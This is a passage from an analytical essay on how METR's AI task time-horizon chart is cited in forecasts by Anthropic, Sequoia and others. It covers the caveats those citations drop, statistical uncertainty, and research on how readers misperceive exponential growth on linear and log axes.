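In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay about the prospect of AI that designs and builds its own successor. They write that the length of tasks AI models can "reliably" complete has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. In their examples, Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. If the trend holds, they expect that in 2026 models will manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

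The examples don't quite match the stated trend. Going from four minutes to 12 hours in two years takes about 7.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months. METR's first figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, well short of an hour and a half. Neither discrepancy affects the forecast much, because it starts from the 12-hour figure and uses the slower rate.

The word "reliably" is more misleading. Favaro and Clark mention the 50% success rate only in a footnote, where they add that the trendline looks the same at 80%. The slopes are similar, but the 80% horizons are much shorter. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. If the horizons double every four months from February 2026, when the model came out, the 50% horizon reaches 80 hours, or two working weeks, after 2.7 doublings, in January 2027. The 80% horizon needs about 6.2 doublings and reaches 80 hours in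 early 2028. A reader who thinks "reliably" means four times out of five will expect week-long work more than a year too soon.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeated both the forecast and the word "reliably", and added that Mythos Preview could "sustain work" for at least 16 hours. Favaro and Clark had written that it could "work for" that long. Both wordings suggest that the figure measures how long the model runs rather than how long a person would take to do the work.

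In one of the essay's scenarios, the exponential turns out to be an S-curve. Progress might stall for lack of energy or computing power, or because more training cannot give models the judgement of a great researcher. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely, since every capability they can measure has followed the same curve and they haven't seen it bend. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the early part of an S-curve doesn't visibly bend either.

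They go on to argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. They expect that Anthropic would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and they announce research into how companies could verify a slowdown. Most of their evidence for this position comes from inside Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. In a standard test of making a small training program run faster, Anthropic's best model went from a roughly threefold speedup to a 52-fold one in under a year. METR's chart mainly provides outside corroboration, which is valuable when a company is describing its own products. It's hard to tell whether Anthropic would have taken a different position if METR's doubling time had stayed at seven months.

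### Sequoia Capital

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital made the longest extrapolation. Its *2026: This is AGI*, published in January 2026, told startup founders that AGI had already arrived, defining it as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia uses METR's chart to forecast what agents will do next, not to support that claim. Extending the chart's seven-month doubling, it expects agents to reliably complete a day's worth of an expert's work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037.

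The 2028 date is fairly cautious. Sequoia writes that today's agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, which is close to Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Four doublings from there would reach an eight-hour day in about May 2028. On the more lenient 50% measure, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within weeks of the post.

Sequoia's 2037 date for a century of work extends the trend by more doublings than METR has observed. At 2,000 hours a year, a century of work is 200,000 hours, or 18.6 doublings from half an hour. METR's whole record, from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, contains about 13. The projection goes from a year's work to a century's in less than four years because a factor of 100 is only 6.6 doublings.

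The meaning of a century-long task is also unclear. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily split up, so it treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Two of Sequoia's examples of a century's work are cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials and mining every customer support ticket ever filed. Much of that work could be split among many agents with short horizons, so it might become possible long before 2037, and METR's chart would have little bearing on when. Sequoia's remaining example, making the whole US tax code coherent, is closer to what METR means because a change in one part affects others.

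Sequoia also did not mention that the trend comes mostly from software tasks, although its list of agents for hire includes specialists in medicine, law and recruiting. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its main tasks. Closing that gap would take 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years at Sequoia's rate. An agent that had to work by looking at a screen would then reach full-day tasks in 2031 or 2032.

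Sequoia admits that agents still hallucinate, lose context and "sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", but it calls these failures increasingly fixable. It advises founders to plan more ambitiously and to build products that do work instead of just talking about it. Venture capital firms do well when founders are ambitious, so one would expect this advice from Sequoia with or without METR's chart. The post doesn't identify any investment that Sequoia made or changed because of the trend, so the chart serves here as an illustration.

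### What happened to the caveats

The wording of each forecast shows which qualifications survived.

| Source | Success rate | Kind of task | Condition on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | "50% time horizon" | "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks" | "extrapolation of this trend predicts" |
| Bengio and colleagues | "around 80% of the time" | "well-specified software engineering tasks" | "If this trend continues" |
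| UK AI Security Institute | "80% of the time" | "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite" | "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law" |
| Anthropic | "reliably"; 50% in a footnote | "software tasks" for a past model, "tasks" in the forecast | "If this trend holds" |
| Sequoia Capital | "reliably"; no figure | "tasks that take human experts a full day" | "If we trace out the exponential" |

Nearly everyone who cites the charts keeps some version of the caveat "if the trend continues". It is easy to include because readers already know that forecasts can fail, and it doesn't change the forecast dates. Writers are more likely to leave out the success rate and the kind of task, though changing either can move a date by years even if the trend continues.

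METR also cautioned more broadly in its original post that, although capabilities were clearly rising very rapidly "in some sense", it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. Bengio and colleagues and AISI both keep this caveat, but Sequoia does not pass it on to founders.

### Effects on spending

The boldest claims about the chart's influence concern money. In the New York Times profile of METR, which The Indian Express also carried, the reporter wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". The reporter added that it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market, and that chief executives were making radical changes of strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The reporter cites no specific executive, fund or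 decision for any of these claims.

METR's chart can't have started the spending on AI, because developers had been multiplying their training compute for more than a decade before METR published it in March 2025. The chart could still have encouraged investors to keep spending, but they had other evidence to consider, including AI companies' revenue.

METR wants its work to inform decisions. It wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of research would feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risks. A company could, for instance, require stronger safeguards once a model passed a certain time horizon. That would link measurement to decisions much more clearly than an essay that mentions a doubling time, but METR was describing a goal rather than an actual case.

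Scaling laws may be more likely to have influenced spending. They describe a regular relationship between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on technical measures, so developers can use them to estimate how much a larger training run should improve performance, though they don't predict dates. Bengio and colleagues write that many developers and investors use them to guide major investment decisions. But a model that improves as predicted may still not be worth its cost. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, and OpenAI discontinued it anyway.

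## What do readers get wrong about the time-horizon chart, and what corrects it?

Calling a 50% horizon "reliable" is one of several misreadings that METR's staff have complained about. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told MIT Technology Review for its February 2026 explainer that people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson's essay, published a month later, quotes her and lists the main misunderstandings as myths. In his January note for METR, Kwa wrote that he still believed the core results, but that many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

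### The hours are human working time

In his newsletter for the publisher Banyan Hill, Ian King misreads the chart's vertical axis as the length of time an AI system can work without a break. Under the heading "AI's Growing Attention Span", he writes that METR tracked how long AI systems can work through real-world tasks "before making mistakes", and that the time they can "stay on task" has doubled roughly every seven months.

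The times on the chart are how long people take to do the tasks, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes much sooner. According to METR, agents take fewer actions than people because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up, and many also write code faster. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that the steps have to follow one another, so a night of short, unrelated jobs doesn't count.

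An example in King's newsletter illustrates the difference. He reports that Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, had seen AI agents finish in hours or days what used to take teams of finance professionals weeks or months. METR's axis corresponds to the weeks or months the people needed, while King's "attention span" would be the hours or days the agents took.

More careful writers make the same mistake. The New York Times profile that The Star reprinted says people really wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck", although its next paragraph correctly explains that METR records how long a human expert took. The name "time horizon" probably adds to the confusion, since it sounds like a limit on how long a machine can keep working. Kwa and colleagues included "the time humans typically take" in their definition from the start, but people tend to leave out the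 humans when they shorten it to the length of tasks that AI can do.

### A 50% horizon is not dependable success

King's phrase "before making mistakes" is also wrong. A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and it makes mistakes on much shorter tasks too.

Readers who notice the 50% can still misunderstand it. They may take it to mean that the model always succeeds on half of the tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is somewhere in between, and gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

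This matters to anyone who plans to run an agent several times and keep the best result. If every task were a coin toss, three attempts at a task would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the tasks with mixed results, they would do so only 62.5% of the time. If GPT-5 cannot do the tasks it always failed, more attempts could not raise that above about two-thirds.

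Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. A passage on the page of Marcus's critique of the Mythos panic describes a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success as "genuinely transformative" for researchers who review each result and throw away the failures. It describes the same system as a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, because such uses need success rates between 95% and 99.9%. Kwa likewise writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when failures are costly or hard to spot.

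Horizons at those levels are far shorter. The first curve METR published for Claude Opus 4.5 crosses 50% at nearly five hours, 95% at just under two minutes, and 98% at about 22 seconds. The last two figures shouldn't be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks could account for most of the failures on very short tasks. Still, they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

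### The tasks are mainly software tasks

When the chart first spread on social media, Marcus and Davis noticed that posts presented a result about software as a claim about tasks in general. None of the tweets they saw considered that the result might not apply to other kinds of thinking. Marcus and Davis had reason to expect a difference, because developers can generate extra training data for programming and check it automatically, which is harder to do in many other fields.

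METR later measured some of the differences between domains. Kwa writes that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use are much shorter, which he attributes partly to models' poor perception. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The figures for other fields are rough. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates some of them from a model's overall benchmark score alone, without a record of which tasks the model passed. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the usual method, and mostly within 25%. It can be very inaccurate when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length, so the exact size of a gap is uncertain. But if the shortcut's errors were similar to those on METR's tasks, they alone would be hard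 pressed to explain the 40- to 100-fold gap for computer use.

Even within software, a task's length isn't always a good guide to its difficulty. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs with real prices. The price of a job should roughly track the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

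METR has begun to test a wider range of work. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Both tasks are relevant to AI research, so the results are little evidence about nursing or sales, but they show that models do worse on open-ended work than on well-defined work even in METR's own field.

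### An hour's horizon does not replace an hour of a job

The first myth on Thompson's list is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. The reasoning behind it is that few jobs involve single pieces of work longer than a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might seem able to do almost any of them. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an early commentary, agreed that an AI able to do anything a person could do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. It reported that many people read METR's paper as predicting this within five years, although the paper's forecast was about software tasks.

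If a one-hour horizon meant that AI could do an hour of anyone's job, AI should have taken over short office tasks soon after models reached one hour. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* asked why this hadn't happened. Part of its answer was that the best systems at the time did worse than people on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks with a median human time of about 112 seconds. Humans scored around 73% and the systems a little over 40%, even though the chart put the systems' horizon at about an hour. Models could also do some tasks that take people much longer than an hour, such as quickly finding information in texts that would take most people days to read.

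Another reason, according to METR, is that the people who set the task times came to each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project would usually need less time. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't be expected to do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

Jobs also consist largely of work that METR's suite leaves out, such as dealing with colleagues and clients, or tasks whose quality no program can judge. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google now show the same thing on a larger scale, with AI handling far shorter research tasks at work than projections from METR's chart imply. He doesn't blame METR's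 researchers, since nobody had such figures when they made the chart.

A doubled horizon also doesn't mean twice as much automation. Kwa points out that when an AI needs help half as often, the remaining failures are probably more complex and take longer to fix. Suppose a person used to step in ten times for six minutes each. If they now step in five times for twelve minutes each, they still spend an hour helping. The chart doesn't include the data needed to measure how much time an AI saves. Kwa writes that researchers would need to record, using data such as screen recordings, how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

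### How uncertain is a single point?

In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which fell to 12 hours after the correction in March. The 95% confidence interval that Lee reported in April ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months and 26 months if it doubles every seven. Claude Opus 4.5's interval was already wide, at roughly 2 to 20 hours. Most earlier models had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction.

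Lee also quotes a Twitter post in which METR's David Rein insisted that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the 14-and-a-half-hour estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The interval's upper end of 66 hours is especially weak, because the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. It comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from any task that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted.

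METR estimates the interval by bootstrapping: it draws many random samples from its results, refits the curve to each one and measures how much the horizon varies. When a model passes most of the hard tasks, the horizon depends on which of its few failures each sample includes. METR has warned that its estimates also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models become too capable for its task suite.

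The published interval leaves out some of the error. METR treats the average human time for a task as exact, even when only one or two people completed it. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the intervals became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, which Kwa had already described as a judgement call. Using top engineers' times would have the opposite effect, making tasks look shorter, because they would be faster than the people METR hired.

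If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This supports Kwa's view that the long-run slope matters most and that any particular model's exact horizon matters much less. Neither account addresses errors that grow with task length, which could distort the slope too, including the apparent acceleration in 2025. Such errors are possible because METR lacks human times for most of its longest tasks, and stronger people may have attempted the harder ones.

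Readers can also go wrong by assuming that equal distances between points on the chart mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

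### What has METR changed?

Since February 2026 METR has kept its measurements on a page that addresses most of these errors. At the top, METR defines a task's length as the time human experts take to complete it. Readers can view the chart at 80% as well as 50%, and can see which tasks each model passed and failed. The page also includes the warning about values above 16 hours. Below the chart, METR answers common questions, including whether the horizon is how long agents can act autonomously ("No") and whether an eight-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs ("No, for three reasons").

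Fithian goes further and suggests reading the horizons alongside diagnostic plots, which show how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. These plots would be especially useful as METR adds longer tasks, because the relationship found for short tasks may not hold for them. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics in their November update.

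All of this helps people who visit METR's page, but most people see the chart as an image in someone else's post. The image comes without the questions and answers, and without the exact intervals, which appear on the page only when a reader moves the cursor over a point. Kwa has doubted that caveats survive reposting at all, and Newsroom America's article supports his doubt. It says that the original plot was often misinterpreted, but also that the plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and the article leaves out the success rate.

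An 80% view is optional, so people who want a striking image can share the 50% view instead. A label that includes the word "human" would be harder to lose because it would be part of the image. But it would only help readers who are confused about running time, not those who take a point estimate as exact.

### Do readers take in uncertainty when they see it?

Several experiments have tested how people respond to uncertain numbers, but none used AI charts, so they are at best a guide to what might work for METR.

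In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) reported experiments with 240 people recruited online, who each looked at 36 graphs presented as election polls, snowfall forecasts or financial predictions. Some participants saw bar charts with error bars. Others saw box plots, gradient plots (which fade as values become less likely) or violin plots (which narrow instead).

In an experiment by Correll and Gleicher, 96 participants compared two estimates and guessed which side would win. Those shown bar charts predicted larger wins and felt more confident than those shown other displays. When the difference between the estimates was not statistically significant, they still rated their confidence at 4.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.15 for the other displays, so redesigning the chart helped only modestly. The result may not fully apply to METR's chart, which plots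 points. The experiment didn't test points, and part of the problem with bars is that people think values inside the bar are more likely than values above it.

Another of their experiments is closer to posting a chart with the error range only in the caption. All 48 participants read the margin of error in text below a bar chart, but only half also saw it drawn as error bars. They then had to say whether the true result would be above or below a stated value. The sensible strategy is to trust the estimate, answering "below" when the stated value is higher than the estimate. Participants did this in 91.6% of trials with error bars and 62.2% without them, yet the group without error bars was more confident, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9. Because this strategy doesn't use the margin of error, the drop is better evidence that the text confused people than that they ignored the uncertainty.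 The experiment had only 24 people in each group and needs repeating, but it gives METR some reason to keep the interval in the image.

People might trust METR less if it made the uncertainty more prominent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, on how stating uncertainty affects trust. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some texts gave only a single number, some added a range, and some added that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

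A range lowered trust in the number only slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations across the four experiments, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. The researchers then tested a range on 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure more uncertain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 participants.

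The BBC range was narrow, whereas METR's can be very wide. In one of the online experiments, readers saw a comparable range: a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range between 17,000 and 215,000. The top was almost 13 times the bottom, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers recognised that the figure was uncertain, and their trust in it didn't fall significantly. These figures described the present or recent past. A horizon also measures something that already exists, but the results may not carry over to forecasts made by extending the trendline.

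Single words of caution did much less. METR used one when it announced Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as "around 4 hrs 49 mins". When van der Bles and colleagues put "around" before a migration figure, readers thought the figure was no more uncertain than when it appeared alone. Adding "estimated" before an unemployment figure had no effect either.

A range alone may not show readers how uncertain an estimate is. In another of the experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some readers and doubled it for others, and this didn't significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR could give readers a comparison by adding that 5 to 66 hours covers more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

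## What does the choice of axis do to readers' expectations?

METR's January 2026 results include 50% horizons for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose someone plots these four numbers on a linear axis from 0 to 320 minutes, then on a log axis from 1 to 320 minutes.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Height on linear axis | Height on log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1% | 22% |
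| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 19% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 67% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 100% | 100% |

On the linear chart, the points barely rise for two years and then shoot up within nine months. Progress looks sudden, and a reader might well ask what changed in 2025. On the log chart, the points climb at a fairly even pace from the start, so progress looks steady and predictable.

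The two charts even give different impressions of the latest step. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 the horizon grew by about 28 minutes a month, and from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 by about 30, so the line on the linear chart stays just as steep. But the horizon was doubling about every three months over the first of those periods and about every six over the second, so the line on the log chart becomes half as steep. Both are correct, because one shows minutes gained and the other shows the rate of multiplication. (The error ranges are too wide for either to say much about whether progress sped up or slowed down.)

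Where the axis starts and ends also affects how the trend looks. Extending the linear axis to 720 minutes to fit Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, moves GPT-5 from 67% of the height down to 30%. Exponential growth on a linear chart therefore always seems to be exploding at the time the chart is drawn. On the log chart, GPT-5 moves only from 93% to 82%. But a log axis has no zero, so the chart's designer has to choose where it starts. If it starts at one second instead of one minute, GPT-4 is more than halfway up, and the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 takes up 46% of the height instead of 78%.

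### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series that grew exponentially from year to year. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it (summarised in Teichman and Zamir, 2022).

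Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described these guesses. A later paper by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restates it. If the true series is $y = e^{bx}$, people continue it as

$$y = \alpha e^{\beta b x}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 or slightly more and $\beta$ is typically below 0.2. In other words, people notice the growth but use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.2 would continue a seven-month doubling as if it took 35 months. Getting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings, which is just under three years at seven months each. The same person would expect it to take more than 14 years. This only illustrates the formula, since nobody has measured $\beta$ for readers of AI charts.

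As that paper's title indicates, extra data points did not improve people's extrapolations, so METR can't count on new points to correct the bias. Inverting the series so that it decreased helped more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, this made people's errors considerably smaller, whether they saw numbers or a graph. Even so, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave mathematically correct answers. An AI chart could show a decreasing series by plotting, for instance, the falling price of a fixed level of performance.

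*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers increasingly cite it. But researchers found the bias again with other methods during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on that experiment.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with Americans in March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They first asked participants to recall how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the last five days. The guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, and understated growth over the period by 45.7%.

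Next they tested two corrections. The first was a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, when cases were doubling every three days. People who read it made more exponential guesses and were more supportive of social distancing. The second correction was forecasting in steps. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some estimated it directly, while others first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The final estimates of those who went step by step were 173% higher than those of people who estimated directly.

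Everyone in that last study knew the doubling time, yet those who went straight to the answer still guessed far lower. Telling people that task lengths double every seven months may therefore not be enough to show them what this implies. AI Digest's list of dates for day-, week- and month-long tasks gives readers the intermediate steps. That should help them understand the trend, though it gives them no more reason to believe the trend will continue.

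### Covid-19 deaths on two axes

A log axis lets readers project exponential growth by continuing a straight line, but it may not remove exponential growth bias for the many people who don't understand the axis.

For *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the country's Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, randomly assigning each person to a linear or a log axis. They asked in which of two periods of about a week the number of deaths had increased more. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, they report that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the log group. Both groups were about equally confident.

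The gap was even larger for a similar question about an invented disease. Romano and colleagues' regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group answered correctly, but only about 10% of the log group did. Guessing would have done much better than 10%, so most of the log group must have misread the chart in the same way. They probably read the height of each rise as the number of people added, as they could have on a linear axis.

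Participants also predicted the total number of deaths a week later, which rose from 39,014 to 54,256. On average, the linear group predicted 63,429 (17% too high) and the log group predicted 71,250 (31% too high). Romano and colleagues counted a prediction as unreasonable if it fell outside the 99% interval of a statistical forecast. About 64% of the log group and 53% of the linear group made such predictions. These errors are in the opposite direction from exponential growth bias. Romano and colleagues suggest that the higher number at the top of the log axis may have raised people's guesses. If so, an AI chart with "one month" or "one year" marked above the last data point could have a similar effect.

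Despite predicting more deaths, the log group was slightly less worried about the health crisis, perhaps because a curve that flattens on a log axis looks reassuring. Romano and colleagues also report that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but this result is weaker than the one on understanding. When they compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in support for closing businesses, preferred reopening date (only about two days apart), willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks.

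Policy preferences differed significantly between the groups only after the researchers adjusted for other answers. The linear group then wanted businesses to stay closed about 15 to 17 days longer. But the chart could have affected some of those answers, such as how worried people were and how well they understood it, because people gave them after seeing it. Adjusting for understanding, for example, compares the minority of the log group who understood the chart, who were unusually able, with ordinary members of the linear group. These people differ in more than the chart they saw, so the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

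*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment on 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw a linear chart of Canada's cases, another saw a log chart and a third saw no chart. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, their support for the instruction to stay at home, and said when they expected nearly everyone to be allowed back to work. The three groups gave essentially the same answers.

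The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Sevi and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts, so their result doesn't contradict the large gap that Romano and colleagues found. On policy, where the experiments do overlap, the simple comparisons agree that the axis made little difference. (Romano and colleagues do cite a further study, by Ryan and Evers, in which the axis affected policy preferences.)

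Canada in April 2020 may also have been a poor place to look for an effect. More than half of the respondents rated the stay-at-home instruction 10 out of 10, so a more alarming chart could hardly have raised their support. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds, or had seen so many charts of both kinds that one more taught them nothing. Since seeing a chart made no difference compared with seeing none, we can't learn much from the experiment about which kind of chart is more persuasive.

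### Reading a chart and predicting from it

All three comprehension questions in the American experiment were about changes over roughly a week. A commenter on the researchers' blog post objected that such questions favour a linear chart, and thought a log chart might do better if people had to judge whether the spread was slowing or predict four weeks ahead. Romano and colleagues replied that they couldn't rule this out.

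A later experiment supports the commenter. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students charts of made-up case counts for three countries, on either a linear or a log axis. The linear group was better at describing the chart, but the log group was better at predicting which of two countries the third would come to resemble.

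| Task | Correct on linear axis | Correct on log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say whether the gap between two countries grew | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third will follow | 60% | 96% |

The students did not predict the number of cases well with either axis. The correct answer was 640. On the linear axis, language students guessed 282 on average and computer science students guessed 414. On the log axis, both groups guessed too high.

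The most common mistake in reading a value on the log axis was to take a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300. The same mistake is easy to make on METR's chart, where the point halfway between one hour and 16 hours is four hours, not eight and a half. Among computer science students, 62% chose 500, compared with 31% of language students, though the difference was not statistically significant.

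*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) tested only predictions. The researchers explained log axes to 122 volunteers, then showed each of them 20 charts, each covering 20 days of an invented epidemic, and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. For the slowest-growing epidemic, estimates were close to correct on the log axis and far too low on the linear one. The log axis helped less with faster epidemics, which people underestimated on both axes.

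For the three fastest epidemics, the linear chart did clearly worst when its axis went up to 10,000 cases, ten times higher than needed to show the first 20 days. The extra height squashed the early growth into a nearly flat line. Something similar would happen if METR put all its results on one linear chart. The best models at visual computer use have horizons at least 40 times shorter than those for the main tasks, so they would sit within the bottom 2.5% of the chart and seem to be making no progress. On a log axis, the computer-use line would run parallel to the main one if the two had the same doubling time.

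These results help explain when a log chart removes exponential growth bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. A log axis shows exponential growth as a straight line, so people can use this skill on it. But they then have to convert a position on the chart back into a number, and untrained readers make mistakes when they do this. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, participants in that study overestimated growth on a log axis when the points followed a perfect curve, but not when they were noisy. METR's points are noisy, which may protect its readers from the same error.

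A short explanation doesn't always teach people to read a log chart. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two explanatory slides, then repeated the questions with more numbers marked on the axis. Among computer science students using the log chart, correct readings of the one-day value rose from 35% to 89%, but among language students they rose only from 50% to 58%. No group answered the questions a second time without seeing the slides, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra labels or from having a second try. Romano and colleagues also explained the axes to their participants, in wording close to the New York Times's, and most of the log group still failed.

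### From epidemics to AI

None of these experiments used AI data, but their findings about reading values probably apply to METR's chart, since a log axis works the same way whatever it measures. METR's chart might even be harder to read than an epidemic chart, because its axis combines seconds, minutes and hours.

The inference is much weaker for people's AI timelines. The epidemic charts had daily data, and people had to predict only days or weeks ahead. METR's chart has a few points a year, and its readers often want to know about the next several years. They also have to decide what time horizon would count as AGI, while readers of the epidemic charts didn't have to decide what counted as a death. People who follow METR's chart closely have probably seen it many times, like the Canadians who had already seen dozens of Covid-19 charts.

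Predictions about AI are also harder to judge. Hutzler and colleagues knew the correct number for day 30 because they had invented their epidemics, but nobody knows the correct time horizon for 2030. Their log axis helped volunteers continue a curve whose growth rate changed gradually. If AI growth slows sharply, a reader who skilfully extends METR's line will be wrong, and one with exponential growth bias may happen to be closer.

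*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that the framing of questions affected their forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. The survey didn't test charts, but the result suggests that expertise in AI doesn't make people immune to the effects of presentation. A simple, direct test would be to show METR's data points to one group on a linear axis and to another on a log axis, and ask both groups when models will reach a time horizon of one working month.

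### Distorted linear axes

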